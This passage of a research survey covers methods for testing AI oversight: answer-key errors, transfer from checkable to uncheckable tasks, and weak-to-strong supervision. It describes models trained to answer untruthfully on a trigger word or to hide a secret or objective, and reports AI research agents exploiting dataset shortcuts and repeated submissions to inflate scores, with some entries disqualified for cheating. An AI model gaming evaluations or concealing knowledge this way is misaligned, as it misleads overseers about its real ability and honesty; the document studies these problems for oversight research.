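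When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only easy-to-hard training exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model because it never used the unbalanced examples, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. On mathematics, CCS and PCA did much worse than usual after training only on correct solutions, but as well as usual or better after training only on incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, since removing the wording effect from a set with only one kind of solution should also remove the information about truth.

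The command data contain an accidental clue, which Canavan and colleagues disclose. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could improve its score by recognising that model's style. Training a simple classifier on surface features such as length and style can reveal some accidental clues before the experiment starts.

The last test mixes mathematics with normative political claims, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Such claims have no factual answer, so a good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. If $G$ stands for a method's scores on the mathematics and $P$ for its scores on the political claims, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the measure is

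$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \frac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and a method gives 1 to every correct solution and −1 to every incorrect one. If it gives 0 to every political claim, its relative confidence is 100%. If it gives 1 to half of the political claims and −1 to the rest, its relative confidence is 50%. Even a method that gave 1 to every political claim would get 67%, but every method without true labels stayed below 60%, including some that separated correct from incorrect mathematics with an AUROC above 0.8.

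None of the methods did reliably well on any of the three problems, and the combinations helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues left out methods that retrain the whole model, including weak-to-strong training. They also call the mixture of mathematics and politics unrealistic. The two kinds of text differ so much that some methods learned to tell them apart, which would be harder if the answerable and unanswerable questions came from the same field.

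### Training a model on a wrong rule

Planted errors and misleading features test whether a judge can detect a problem in the material. To test whether a model is withholding what it knows, researchers can build the model itself. In an early example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used 12 datasets to train models that make systematic errors if the word "Bob" appears in the prompt and answer normally otherwise.

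The model therefore gives untruthful answers in a context that the researchers control, and the researchers know the right answer to every question. They train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, using only prompts without "Bob". They then test whether the probe still gives the right answers when "Bob" appears and the model's own answers are wrong. This imitates training a probe on cases that a supervisor can judge and relying on it in cases that the supervisor can't.

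The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. If the AUROC were 0.90 without "Bob" and 0.40 with it, the probe would reach about 0.85. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those in its training set. A separate method that looked for unusual activations detected when a model was answering untruthfully with an AUROC of 0.95. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) later repeated the experiment on recurrent networks instead of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

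More recent work uses models built to keep a secret. The model in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) gives hints about a secret word, and testers try to extract it, for instance by asking the model to print the word as if it were a file name. Guesses at the secret word are easy to score because the builders chose it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes a test in which an AI investigator tries to reconstruct a hidden instruction from the model's behaviour and a list of candidate words. The 2025 auditing game applies the same idea to a more complicated secret, a hidden objective.

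Quirky models provide unusually clean ground truth, but the marked context probably makes the investigator's job easier. A quirky model learns two separate ways of answering and a word that switches between them. Brief additional training may also change what the model says without much affecting how it represents the truth internally, which would explain why Mallen and colleagues had most success with probes of the middle layers. A model trained on thousands of verdicts to give answers its supervisor accepts would have no such switch, and its training might never have required it to work out the true answer separately. A probe that fails on a quirky model is unlikely to work in that harder case, so quirky models are better for ruling methods out than for showing that a method is safe to rely on.

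## Checking the answer key for errors

Every source of answers described so far contains some mistakes. In an ordinary test, a low key error rate (the share of items on which the answer key is wrong) changes most scores by only a few points. It does much more harm in a study of supervision, because most of the key's errors are usually among the divergent items.

### How errors collect among the divergent items

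Suppose a supervisor judges 1,000 yes/no items and gets 800 right, while the key is wrong on 50. If their errors are independent, the supervisor is right on 40 of those 50 items, but all 40 look like the supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor is also wrong on 190 of the 950 items where the key is right. The two therefore disagree on 230 items, and the key is wrong on 40 of these, or 17%, compared with 5% of the whole set. On the other 10 items where the key is wrong, the supervisor is wrong too, so the two agree.

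If $a$ is the supervisor's accuracy and $e$ the key error rate, the key is wrong and the supervisor right on a share $ae$ of all items. The supervisor is wrong and the key right on $(1-a)(1-e)$. The share of divergent items on which the key is wrong is therefore

$$\frac{ae}{ae + (1-a)(1-e)}$$

A student that always answers correctly should score 100% on divergent items, but it loses a point wherever the answer key is wrong. Its measured score is therefore 100% minus the percentage of divergent items that the key gets wrong.

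| Supervisor's accuracy | Key error rate | Divergent items per 1,000 | Share on which the key is wrong | Score of a student that is always right | The same with four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 230 | 17% | 83% | 80% |
| 80% | 18% | 308 | 47% | 53% | 49% |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 50% | 50% | 49% |

An error rate of 18% is plausible. Experts disputed 18% of the answers in part of Humanity's Last Exam, and the audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench also found rates well above 5%. In the bottom row, the key is fairly good and the supervisor is an expert, yet a perfect student scores only about 50% on the yes/no items, the same as guessing. If the key is wrong more often than the supervisor, the perfect student scores below 50%. A study of expert supervisors therefore needs a much more accurate key than a study of novices.

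With more than two options, the supervisor and the key can both be wrong and still disagree. If each wrong answer is random among the $K-1$ wrong options, they differ on $(K-2)/(K-1)$ of the items that both get wrong. With four options, this adds about 7 divergent items to the 230 in the top row, and a perfect student is marked wrong on all of them. However, the perfect student's score of 49% is still well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

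Errors in the answer key distort comparisons between students less than the scores. In the earlier example, Student A and Student B scored 60% and 40% on divergent items with a perfect key. If 5% of the key's answers were wrong, and these errors were unrelated to the supervisor's or students' errors, the students would score about 53% and 35%. Student A would still be well ahead, but a reader would think both students had copied more of the supervisor's mistakes than they had.

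Audits show the same concentration of errors. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, rechecked a benchmark that asks which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "study" means an investigation or the report on it. Lexicographers reviewed 363 labels that AI models disputed and replaced 211 of them (58%), or only 4% of the benchmark's 4,917 items. The benchmark was a corrected version of an older one, so an earlier review had missed these errors.

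The program that compares answers with the key can also be at fault. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 152 apparent model errors on samples from three benchmarks. They attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grading program and four to the model. One program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key contained the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Researchers should therefore check how answers were compared before asking experts to redo any physics.

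### Errors that never appear

When the key and the supervisor make the same mistake, they agree, so the item isn't counted as divergent. Suppose the key is again wrong on 50 of 1,000 items, but the supervisor makes the same 50 errors. Only 150 of the supervisor's 200 mistakes then appear as divergent items. The key is right on all 150, so checking them finds no errors in the key. But a student that answers every item correctly scores 95% against the key, while one that repeats the 50 shared errors and gets everything else right scores 100%.

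This problem is likely when an expert panel writes the key and experts from the same field supervise, or when the key and the supervisor come from related AI models. The missing items may be the most important in the study, because they are the ones the supervisor's whole community gets wrong.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they compare a new diagnostic test with an established one that is sometimes wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 people. The two tests disagree on nine people, and a definitive test supports the new one in eight of those cases. Someone who rechecked only those nine would count eight errors by the established test and one by the new one. The true numbers are 15 and 8, because both tests are also wrong about seven of the people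 they agree on.

Correcting the record only where the tests disagree makes the new test look better than it is. Its agreement with the record rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, although its true accuracy is 96.4%. According to the guidance, even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the agreement. This happens because the corrections can turn disagreements into agreements but leave existing agreements unchanged.

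*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, published in 2025, examined all 46 cases in which either of two models disagreed with the human labels, and found that the annotators had made many of the errors. Counting those cases as correct would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. The study calls that figure premature, because nobody had checked whether the models and the annotators were both wrong on the items where they agreed.

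The FDA objects to the error rates, not to the corrected labels. A researcher can use a divergent item to test a student if experts have settled it properly, but cannot work out from the corrected items alone how often the supervisor or the key is wrong.

### A procedure for re-checking

The FDA suggests applying the definitive test to every disagreement and to a random sample of agreements. For an answer key, this becomes four steps:

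1. Give the divergent items to qualified people who have seen neither the key nor anyone else's answer, and have them answer from scratch.
2. Mix in a random sample of the items on which supervisor and key agree, without saying which are which. Reviewers who know that every item is in dispute may look too hard for a fault.
3. Apply a decision rule fixed in advance, and put the items it cannot settle in an undecided class.
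4. Compare at least part of the key with a second key of a different kind.

Philippov and colleagues' review shows how the first three steps can work, although it included no random sample of undisputed items. Three lexicographers worked separately, without seeing the existing label or any model's preferred answer. A sense needed two of their three votes to be accepted. The lexicographers were unanimous on only 124 of the 363 items, and the rule removed 56 because at least two reviewers could not answer or all three chose different senses. The screen highlighted senses marked as plausible in the earlier annotation or by the models, so the review was not completely blind. The instructions said that a highlight was not a hint, but Philippov and colleagues accept that the highlighting may have influenced the reviewers.

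The random sample makes it possible to estimate the overall key error rate. If $D$ is the share of items that are divergent, $r_D$ the error rate the reviewers find among them, and $r_A$ the rate they find among the agreed items, the estimate is

$$\hat{e} = D\,r_D + (1-D)\,r_A$$

In the first example, reviewers would find 40 errors in the key among the 230 divergent items. Suppose they also check 300 of the 770 agreed items and find four errors, or 1.3%. That implies about 10 errors among all 770 and an overall error rate of 5%. The estimate for the agreed items is rough, since four errors in 300 are compatible with about 3 to 26 errors in the 770. The overall rate is therefore probably between 4% and 7%. If the reviewers check $n$ agreed items and find no errors, the error rate among all agreed items could still be as high as about $3/n$, so it takes roughly 300 items without an error to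 show that the rate is below 1%.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) uses the same calculation to estimate how often AI models reach correct answers by shortcuts. Experts with PhDs judged 300 solutions without knowing which ones an automatic check had flagged. After allowing for shortcuts the check had missed, the estimate rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry.

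Blind re-answering cannot reveal a mistake that the reviewers share with the key, so the second key should have different weaknesses.

| Existing key | Error it may contain | Second key with different weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answer to a mathematics problem | A slip in the writer's derivation | A program that works out small cases by trying every possibility |
| Test suite | Inputs that no test includes | Engineers who compare the code with the original request |
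| Expert panel | A belief the whole field shares | Unpublished measurements |
| Planted fault | A change that does no harm | Specialists who do not know where the change is |

### What two keys can reveal

Two keys can give an estimate of their error rates even if nobody knows which one is right when they differ. With yes/no items, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has error rate $e$ and their errors are independent, the share of items on which they disagree is

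$$m = 2e(1-e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2m}}{2}$$

If two keys disagree on 9.5% of items and have equal error rates, each would be wrong on 5% of them. The keys would also disagree on 9.5% of items if one were wrong on 1% and the other on 8.7%.

Shared errors cause a more serious failure. Suppose both keys are wrong on the same 4% of items, and each is also wrong on another 1%, independently. Each key has a true error rate of 5%, but they disagree on only about 2% of items, so the formula gives an error rate of 1%, a fifth of the true rate.

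When two answer keys differ on a yes/no item, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 9.5% of items, their error rates average at least 4.75%. Keys that agree closely can still have high error rates, because both can be wrong on the same items.

### The medical approach

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to avoid assuming that the two error rates are equal. Their method is an early example of a latent class model, a statistical model in which nobody observes the true category directly. Each test has two error rates, because it can miss the disease or report it in a healthy person. Two tests in one population therefore have four unknown error rates, and the share of people who are ill is a fifth unknown. The results fall into four groups (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement), but any three groups' shares determine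 the fourth, so the results provide only three independent numbers, which is too few to determine five unknowns.

A second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its share of ill people. There are then six numbers for six unknowns. The second population helps because disagreements are mostly false alarms in a group where few people are ill, but mainly missed cases in a group where most people are ill.

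The example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

From these counts alone, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had the disease. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium study had also tried both tests on 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. Among these patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The close match is encouraging, but these confirmed cases can't be used to check the estimated false alarm rates.

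The method assumes that the two populations contain different shares of ill people, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the tests err independently among people with the same true condition. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own two skin tests fit that description poorly. A later study of a bacterial disease in sheep and goats, *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, did not assume independence between two antibody tests because both measure the same biological process. It added terms for shared errors, which also have to be estimated.

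For code, the two tests could be a test suite and a panel of engineers, and the condition could be that a program contains a fault. The two populations could be programs by a weak model and programs by a strong one, since the share of faulty programs should differ between them. But the strong model's faults are probably subtler. Both tests would then miss more of them, which breaks the assumption of constant error rates, and would often miss the same ones, which breaks independence. If the two tests made exactly the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and the method could estimate an error rate of zero for both.

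With three keys, one population is enough, because there are seven numbers for seven unknowns. Shared errors are still a problem. If two of the keys come from similar panels and make the same mistakes, the estimates will overstate the accuracy of those two and understate the accuracy of the third, even though the third may be the only key that is right on the items where the other two share a mistake.

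The FDA warns that different latent class models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different error rates, and it recommends reporting results from several. The method can also require a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a plan for a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, estimates that measuring a detection rate of 70% to within about five points will take 50,000 samples. Most answer keys are far smaller. When qualified reviewers are available, having them re-answer a random sample is simpler and requires fewer assumptions. A latent class estimate is more useful as a second opinion, or when reviewers cannot determine the correct answers.

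### Using strong models to find suspect items

Strong models can search thousands of items for likely errors at a lower cost than any expert panel. Philippov and colleagues sent an item to the lexicographers if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed its label. More than half of the flagged labels proved wrong, so this used the experts' time well, but it did not show that the other labels were right. A threshold of five would have added 59 items, and a threshold of one would have brought the total to 867.

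Models can also overlook faults that people notice. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, three people checked 127 questions, and the majority judged 15.7% of them ambiguous or badly labelled. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 10.5% of questions faulty in these ways, and GPT-5.4 judged 2.6% faulty. The comparison is rough because the models' percentages seem to refer to a larger set and the 127 questions deliberately included many that a model had flagged. A model's confidence can also help reveal faults. Zhai and colleagues found that models became about 2 to 11 points more confident once reviewers had repaired a faulty question. That difference is probably too small to identify individual faults.

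The larger danger is bias when the model that flags items for review is also being tested. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 yes/no items correctly, and the key has 50 errors. The first model shares 25 of those errors, while the second model's mistakes are unrelated to them. Experts then review, without making mistakes, every item on which the first model and the key disagree. They correct 25 errors but never see the 25 that the first model shares. Against the corrected key, the first model scores 92.5% and the second 88%, although they are equally accurate. The FDA rejects the equivalent practice in medicine, where a new test's result helps determine the truth against which the test is judged.

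The physics audit is open to this objection. On four of the six benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They removed faulty questions from that group, but a faulty question on which the model happened to match the key stayed in and counted in its favour. GPT-5.6-Sol led two other models on one of the three benchmarks drawn from public sources before the audit, and on all three after it. It may be the best of the three models at physics, but selecting questions this way would also have helped it.

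Using a model to flag items for review can favour similar models, even when independent experts make the final decision. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that every correction moved a label towards a reading that at least one leading model preferred. They checked for this bias by testing model families not used for the flagging, including one released afterwards.

Researchers studying supervision can reduce this bias by using models from families they are not testing, and by sending an item for review if any of these models disagrees with the key. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the items where no model disagreed, because those are the only items where they can find errors that the key shares with all the models.

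## How far results carry over to tasks nobody can check

An answer key can exist only if some person or procedure can settle its questions. A researcher can hide the key from the supervisor, but somebody can still check the answers. Researchers worry most about tasks nobody can check, such as judging whether a system more capable than any expert is safe to release. Studies with answer keys are informative about those tasks only if methods that work on checkable tasks also work when nobody can check the answers.

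### Why success on a proxy is hard to validate

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which people want a model to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to supervise. In their honesty example, designing a revealing experiment is the true task, and predicting the results of existing tests is the proxy. Their argument has four steps:

1. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human approval does not indicate correctness, so a model trained directly on human judgements will learn their flaws.
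2. Developers can instead train the model on a proxy and hope that its ability carries over to the true task.
3. To measure whether the ability carried over, they would have to score the model's work on the true task.
4. Nobody can score that work reliably, which is why the developers needed a proxy.

The argument also applies to tests of supervision. A method that recovers the whole performance gap on mathematics has succeeded on a proxy for the oversight gap. It may also work on the true task, but nobody can measure directly whether it does.

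Some people expect that training models on more kinds of checkable tasks will eventually make them good at uncheckable tasks too. They can cite models' skill at writing, since nobody can define good writing exactly. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can usually recognise good writing, so developers can train models on human judgements of it. Skill at writing is therefore weak evidence that training on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks on which human judgement fails.

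Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, is especially exposed to this problem. The most direct test would be to release a powerful system and see whether it causes harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that a task may be fuzzy partly because its outcomes can't safely be used as feedback. Alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the system they want to release. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure its score and try again.

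Evidence from several papers is also hard to combine, because the papers may share the same errors. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. Other sciences can often correct such mistakes through later experiments, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to a model's release before anyone finds the error.

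One commenter on the forum version of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues expects people to notice that some AI-generated research is poor and to discount all of it, so that the main harm is lost productivity, not false confidence. This is plausible, but deciding how much to discount the research requires estimating how often it is wrong. Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, argues that part of the problem is easier to check than the paper implies, because engineers can measure whether their tests covered the relevant situations and whether the system behaved acceptably in each. The commenter accepts that these measurements do not show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment, and expects the hardest cases to be systems that behave differently when someone is measuring them.

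A third commenter gave an example from finance. Before 2008, analysts priced packages of loans using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Holding back some of that data as a test would probably not have exposed the mistake, because the test data would have come from the same period. Similarly, holding back some checkable tasks as a test does not show how a method behaves on uncheckable ones.

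### Three ways to respond

Researchers can test whether methods transfer between different kinds of checkable task. If a method developed on code also works on science questions with an expert panel's answer key, it is less likely to depend on something peculiar to code. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test closer to the true task, in which researchers train models on different proxies and compare the models on research problems solved after their training data ends.

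A second response is to understand generalization well enough to predict when an ability will carry over. Researchers could then rely on the prediction where they cannot measure the result.

The third is to improve how well people judge the true task, for example by choosing and training judges carefully or by splitting the task into parts that are easier to check. Even a slow and expensive way of judging the true task could validate a cheaper proxy on a small sample. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are good enough. Some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, and most methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

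The original problem remains in all three responses, because researchers can test a theory of generalization or a better way of judging only on tasks with known answers. Each response can still provide evidence, and most of it so far comes from transfer tests.

### From easy questions to hard ones

In an early series of experiments, described in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions that people could label easily and tested them on harder ones. They used four sets of questions, including school science, college science and mathematics word problems, and measured difficulty in seven ways, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Easy word problems, for example, took two or three steps, and hard ones took six to eleven.

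Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, compares three scores on the hard questions:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

Here "untrained" means that the model had been pretrained but given no labelled examples of the task. Easy examples usually produced 70 to 100% of the gain that hard ones did. Hase and colleagues suggest that examples of any difficulty may draw out knowledge the model already has. They also found performance could start to fall when the difference in difficulty was large enough.

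*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that models trained to answer easy mathematics problems often did poorly on harder ones, but models trained to evaluate answers to easy problems could still usefully evaluate answers to harder ones. Training the answering model with such an evaluator, using human labels only for the easier problems (levels 1 to 3 of 5), worked better than two standard ways of training on the full set.

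Later work is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of models. They split each of six datasets into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training usually helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than with no training.

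The two studies' results may conflict partly because "hard" means something different in each. Kordi and colleagues found that questions people consider hard are often not hard for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one mathematics set and −0.08 in another. A set that people consider easy may therefore include many questions that are hard for models, which would make it good training for hard questions in general.

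The human measure of difficulty is more relevant to supervision, because people can reliably label only what they find easy. However, even the hardest questions in these studies had recorded answers, so the large step from third-grade to college science is still within what people can check.

### Choosing which labels to trust

Uzunoğlu and colleagues introduced trust functions to identify which of a weak supervisor's labels are correct. A trust function is a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate the chance that a label is right. The researchers train it on questions with known answers and apply it to questions without ground-truth labels. They then train the student only on the labels rated most likely to be right.

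Uzunoğlu and colleagues' results look almost as good as those from training on true labels. Like Hase and colleagues, they measure gains from the untrained student's score. Their students recovered 93 to 114% of the gain from true labels on world knowledge, 89 to 93% on mathematics with the main family of models, and 76 to 110% on chess.

These percentages are not PGRs, which are measured from the supervisor's score. That starting point matters, for example, for the largest student in the world-knowledge tests, whose supervisor scored 52.6%.

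| Student's training | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery from the untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.78 | 0% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 0.97 | 87% |
| Most trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 1.00 | 101% |
| True labels | 87.0% | 1.00 | 100% |

The student would have had a PGR of 0.78 before learning anything from its supervisor. A reader comparing studies therefore needs the student's score before that training as well as the PGR.

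Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested how well trust functions transfer. They used AUROC to measure how well a function separates correct labels from incorrect ones. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Trust function trained on | Applied to | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Each of five multiple-choice sets | New questions from the same set | 0.82 |
| MMLU, another multiple-choice set | The same five sets | 0.92 |
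| Chess puzzles | The same five sets | 0.56 |

The function trained on chess was barely better than guessing when applied to general knowledge. The 0.92 also needs caution, because MMLU's auxiliary training questions include some from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the function may have been trained on some of the questions it was later tested on. With one of the supervisors, it scored 0.997 or higher on three science sets from those two collections, but only 0.85 on a fourth science set and 0.76 on questions about social situations. The average for these last two sets is about 0.81, close to the result within a single set.

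The mathematics result is a better example of transfer. The researchers trained the trust function on one set of problems, used it to select labels for a harder set, and tested the students on a third set, made up of competition problems. One supervisor solved fewer than 5% of the competition problems, yet its students recovered over 90% of the gain from true labels. But all three sets contain problems with exact answers, so the result shows transfer only between tasks of that kind.

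### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study

The fullest recent test comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Each copy proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared its findings with the others. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the stronger one had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

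Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. The researchers then applied two of the agents' best ideas to mathematics and code, where the task was to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not the methods themselves.

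Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was about twice the best human-tuned one. The second idea had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgements, which were much less accurate for code. A researcher could have predicted this failure, but only with an answer key to show that those judgements were inaccurate.

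If the researchers chose the adjusted settings by comparing scores, those scores also came from an answer key. A developer working on a task nobody can check could not tune a method this way, so the transfer results may be somewhat optimistic.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's production training system. They prompted the untrained student to pick the better of two replies, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. They used the strength and stability of its preferences to estimate which of the supervisor's labels were probably wrong, then trained the student on corrected labels. The improvement was 0.5 points, small enough to be due to chance.

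Anthropic describes this idea as the agents' most effective, but the technical report lists its PGR in the original experiment as 0.78. The best method reached 0.97, so that method seems not to have been tried in production. Wen and colleagues blame weak signals from the larger model's initial preferences and suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way. This is a single failed transfer with a plausible technical explanation, so it is weak evidence about the other ideas.

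### Shortcuts that survive a new test

Wen and colleagues tried to remove patterns that would reveal the labels. In the code set, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty. The agents still found patterns that none of the researchers had expected. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In code, an agent grouped solutions by which model had probably written them and identified which groups contained more mistakes.

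Both shortcuts can produce a high PGR without the student learning anything useful from its supervisor. They would also be unreliable in a real oversight gap. If most models share a misconception, for example, the most common answer will be wrong.

Each dataset had a second test set intended to expose methods that worked only on the original material. The second mathematics set used competition problems, and the second code set used harder programming problems. Some methods that exploited shortcuts passed these tests too. The most likely reason is that the same process generated the solutions in both sets, so the same patterns remained.

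The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some kept the best result from many random variations of a method. Suppose 100 variations each have a true accuracy of 80% and are scored on a 1,000-item test. If their scoring errors are independent, the best will score about 83% by luck. With a supervisor at 75% and a ceiling at 85%, its PGR would appear to be about 0.8 instead of the true 0.5. In practice, every variation answers the same questions, so their errors would overlap and the effect would be smaller.

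Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says the researchers detected cheating and disqualified those entries, but this protects the published results only against the shortcuts they recognised. The best idea also worked on two other datasets, which is stronger evidence that it does more than exploit a pattern in one.

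### Changing the material and the supervisor's errors

Other studies suggest that transfer depends on exactly what changes. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* reports one of the larger successes.

In the 2026 paper, a student model learned only from mathematics, with help from a small specialist model. Its score on GPQA Diamond, the science questions whose answer key came from an expert panel, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, higher than the specialist's 51.8%. On a test of following instructions, the same student gained only 0.7 points. Reasoning learned from mathematics may help with science questions that need calculation, but it seems to help much less with a task as different as following instructions.

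*CritICL* (2026) helps a stronger model by showing it critiques of smaller models' typical mistakes. Critiques from mathematics helped with science questions and vice versa, but less than critiques from the same field did. A possible explanation is that some mistakes, such as skipped steps and missing constraints, occur in both fields, while others, such as confusing two scientific concepts, do not.

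Changing how a problem is represented can prevent transfer even when the underlying procedure stays the same. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that, with most training methods, training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones in the same representation. When the representation changed, there was almost no transfer, and performance sometimes dropped.

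A method that works when the supervisor makes familiar mistakes may also fail when unfamiliar data leads it to make different ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) compare such a supervisor to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label images with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative.

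### Testing on a second source

Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during development and then testing on entirely new ones. The evidence on shortcuts and unfamiliar supervisors suggests a stricter procedure:

1. Develop the method on one source of answers, scoring it as often as necessary.
2. Fix the method and all its settings, including how it will choose any settings that depend on the new data. That choice must not use the second key.
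3. Choose a second source with a different kind of key and a supervisor who makes different kinds of mistakes.
4. Write down the expected result, then have someone outside the development team score the method once.
5. Report the results separately, including the scores on divergent items and those of the untrained student and the ceiling model.

The second source should differ in more than its subject. These pairs would change several things at once:

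| Develop on | Test on | How the supervisor's errors change |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, with a supervisor who runs a few simple tests | Graduate-level science questions, with non-experts | From missed edge cases to missing knowledge |
| Mathematics, with a small model as supervisor | Unpublished experimental results, with human researchers | From a small model's mistakes to shared human assumptions |
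| Research papers with planted errors, with a hurried expert | Long arguments with natural errors, with a non-expert | From overlooked passages to plausible claims the supervisor cannot assess |

Averaging the results would hide what the second test shows. A method with a PGR of 0.75 on one source and −0.25 on the other has the same average as a method that scores 0.25 on both, but only the first method makes the student worse than its supervisor on one source.

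If the researchers revise the method after a disappointing result, the second source becomes part of development, and they need a third for the final test. Because good sources are scarce, researchers have a practical reason to learn as much as they can from the first test on each one.

### Interpreting the result

If a method fails on the second source, that is evidence against the claim that it works regardless of the task or the supervisor's errors. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should check that the ceiling model does well, that the answer key is right on the divergent items and that the method ran as intended. If these checks find no problem, researchers have a reason not to rely on the method for tasks nobody can check, at least until they understand why it failed.

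If a method also succeeds on a second source, it is less likely to depend on something found only in the first. It could still depend on features the two sources share, including checkability, which every source with an answer key has. Checkability may matter because developers can train models to be correct on checkable tasks, but may have trained the same models mainly on human approval for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A student model might then clearly represent the right answer to a mathematics problem but only the popular answer to a question about safety.

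Testing a method on more sources of ground truth gives better evidence that it will work on others, but the evidence improves slowly. Suppose a method succeeds on five sources chosen at random from a large group. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate across the group is still about 45%, because a method that failed that often would pass all five tests about 5% of the time. This bound applies only to the group the researchers sampled, and they cannot sample sources from tasks nobody can check.

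Predictions written down before each test can be as useful as the results. If researchers repeatedly and correctly predict which methods will transfer and which will fail, they have some evidence that they understand why. Their predictions about uncheckable tasks would then deserve more confidence than a record of unexplained successes. The predictions should cover sources that are progressively harder to check, such as questions on which experts take longer to agree, because a theory that becomes less accurate as checking gets harder is unlikely to hold for tasks nobody can check.

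## Costs and choosing a mix of sources

Testing a method on a second source requires paying for a second answer key. Published prices for one item with its answer range from about $1, for a legal question that an expert checks in two minutes, to over $40,000, for an open conjecture that an AI system settles. A study of supervision mostly needs items that the supervisor gets wrong, which can each cost several times as much as an ordinary item.

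### Questions, checks and test tasks

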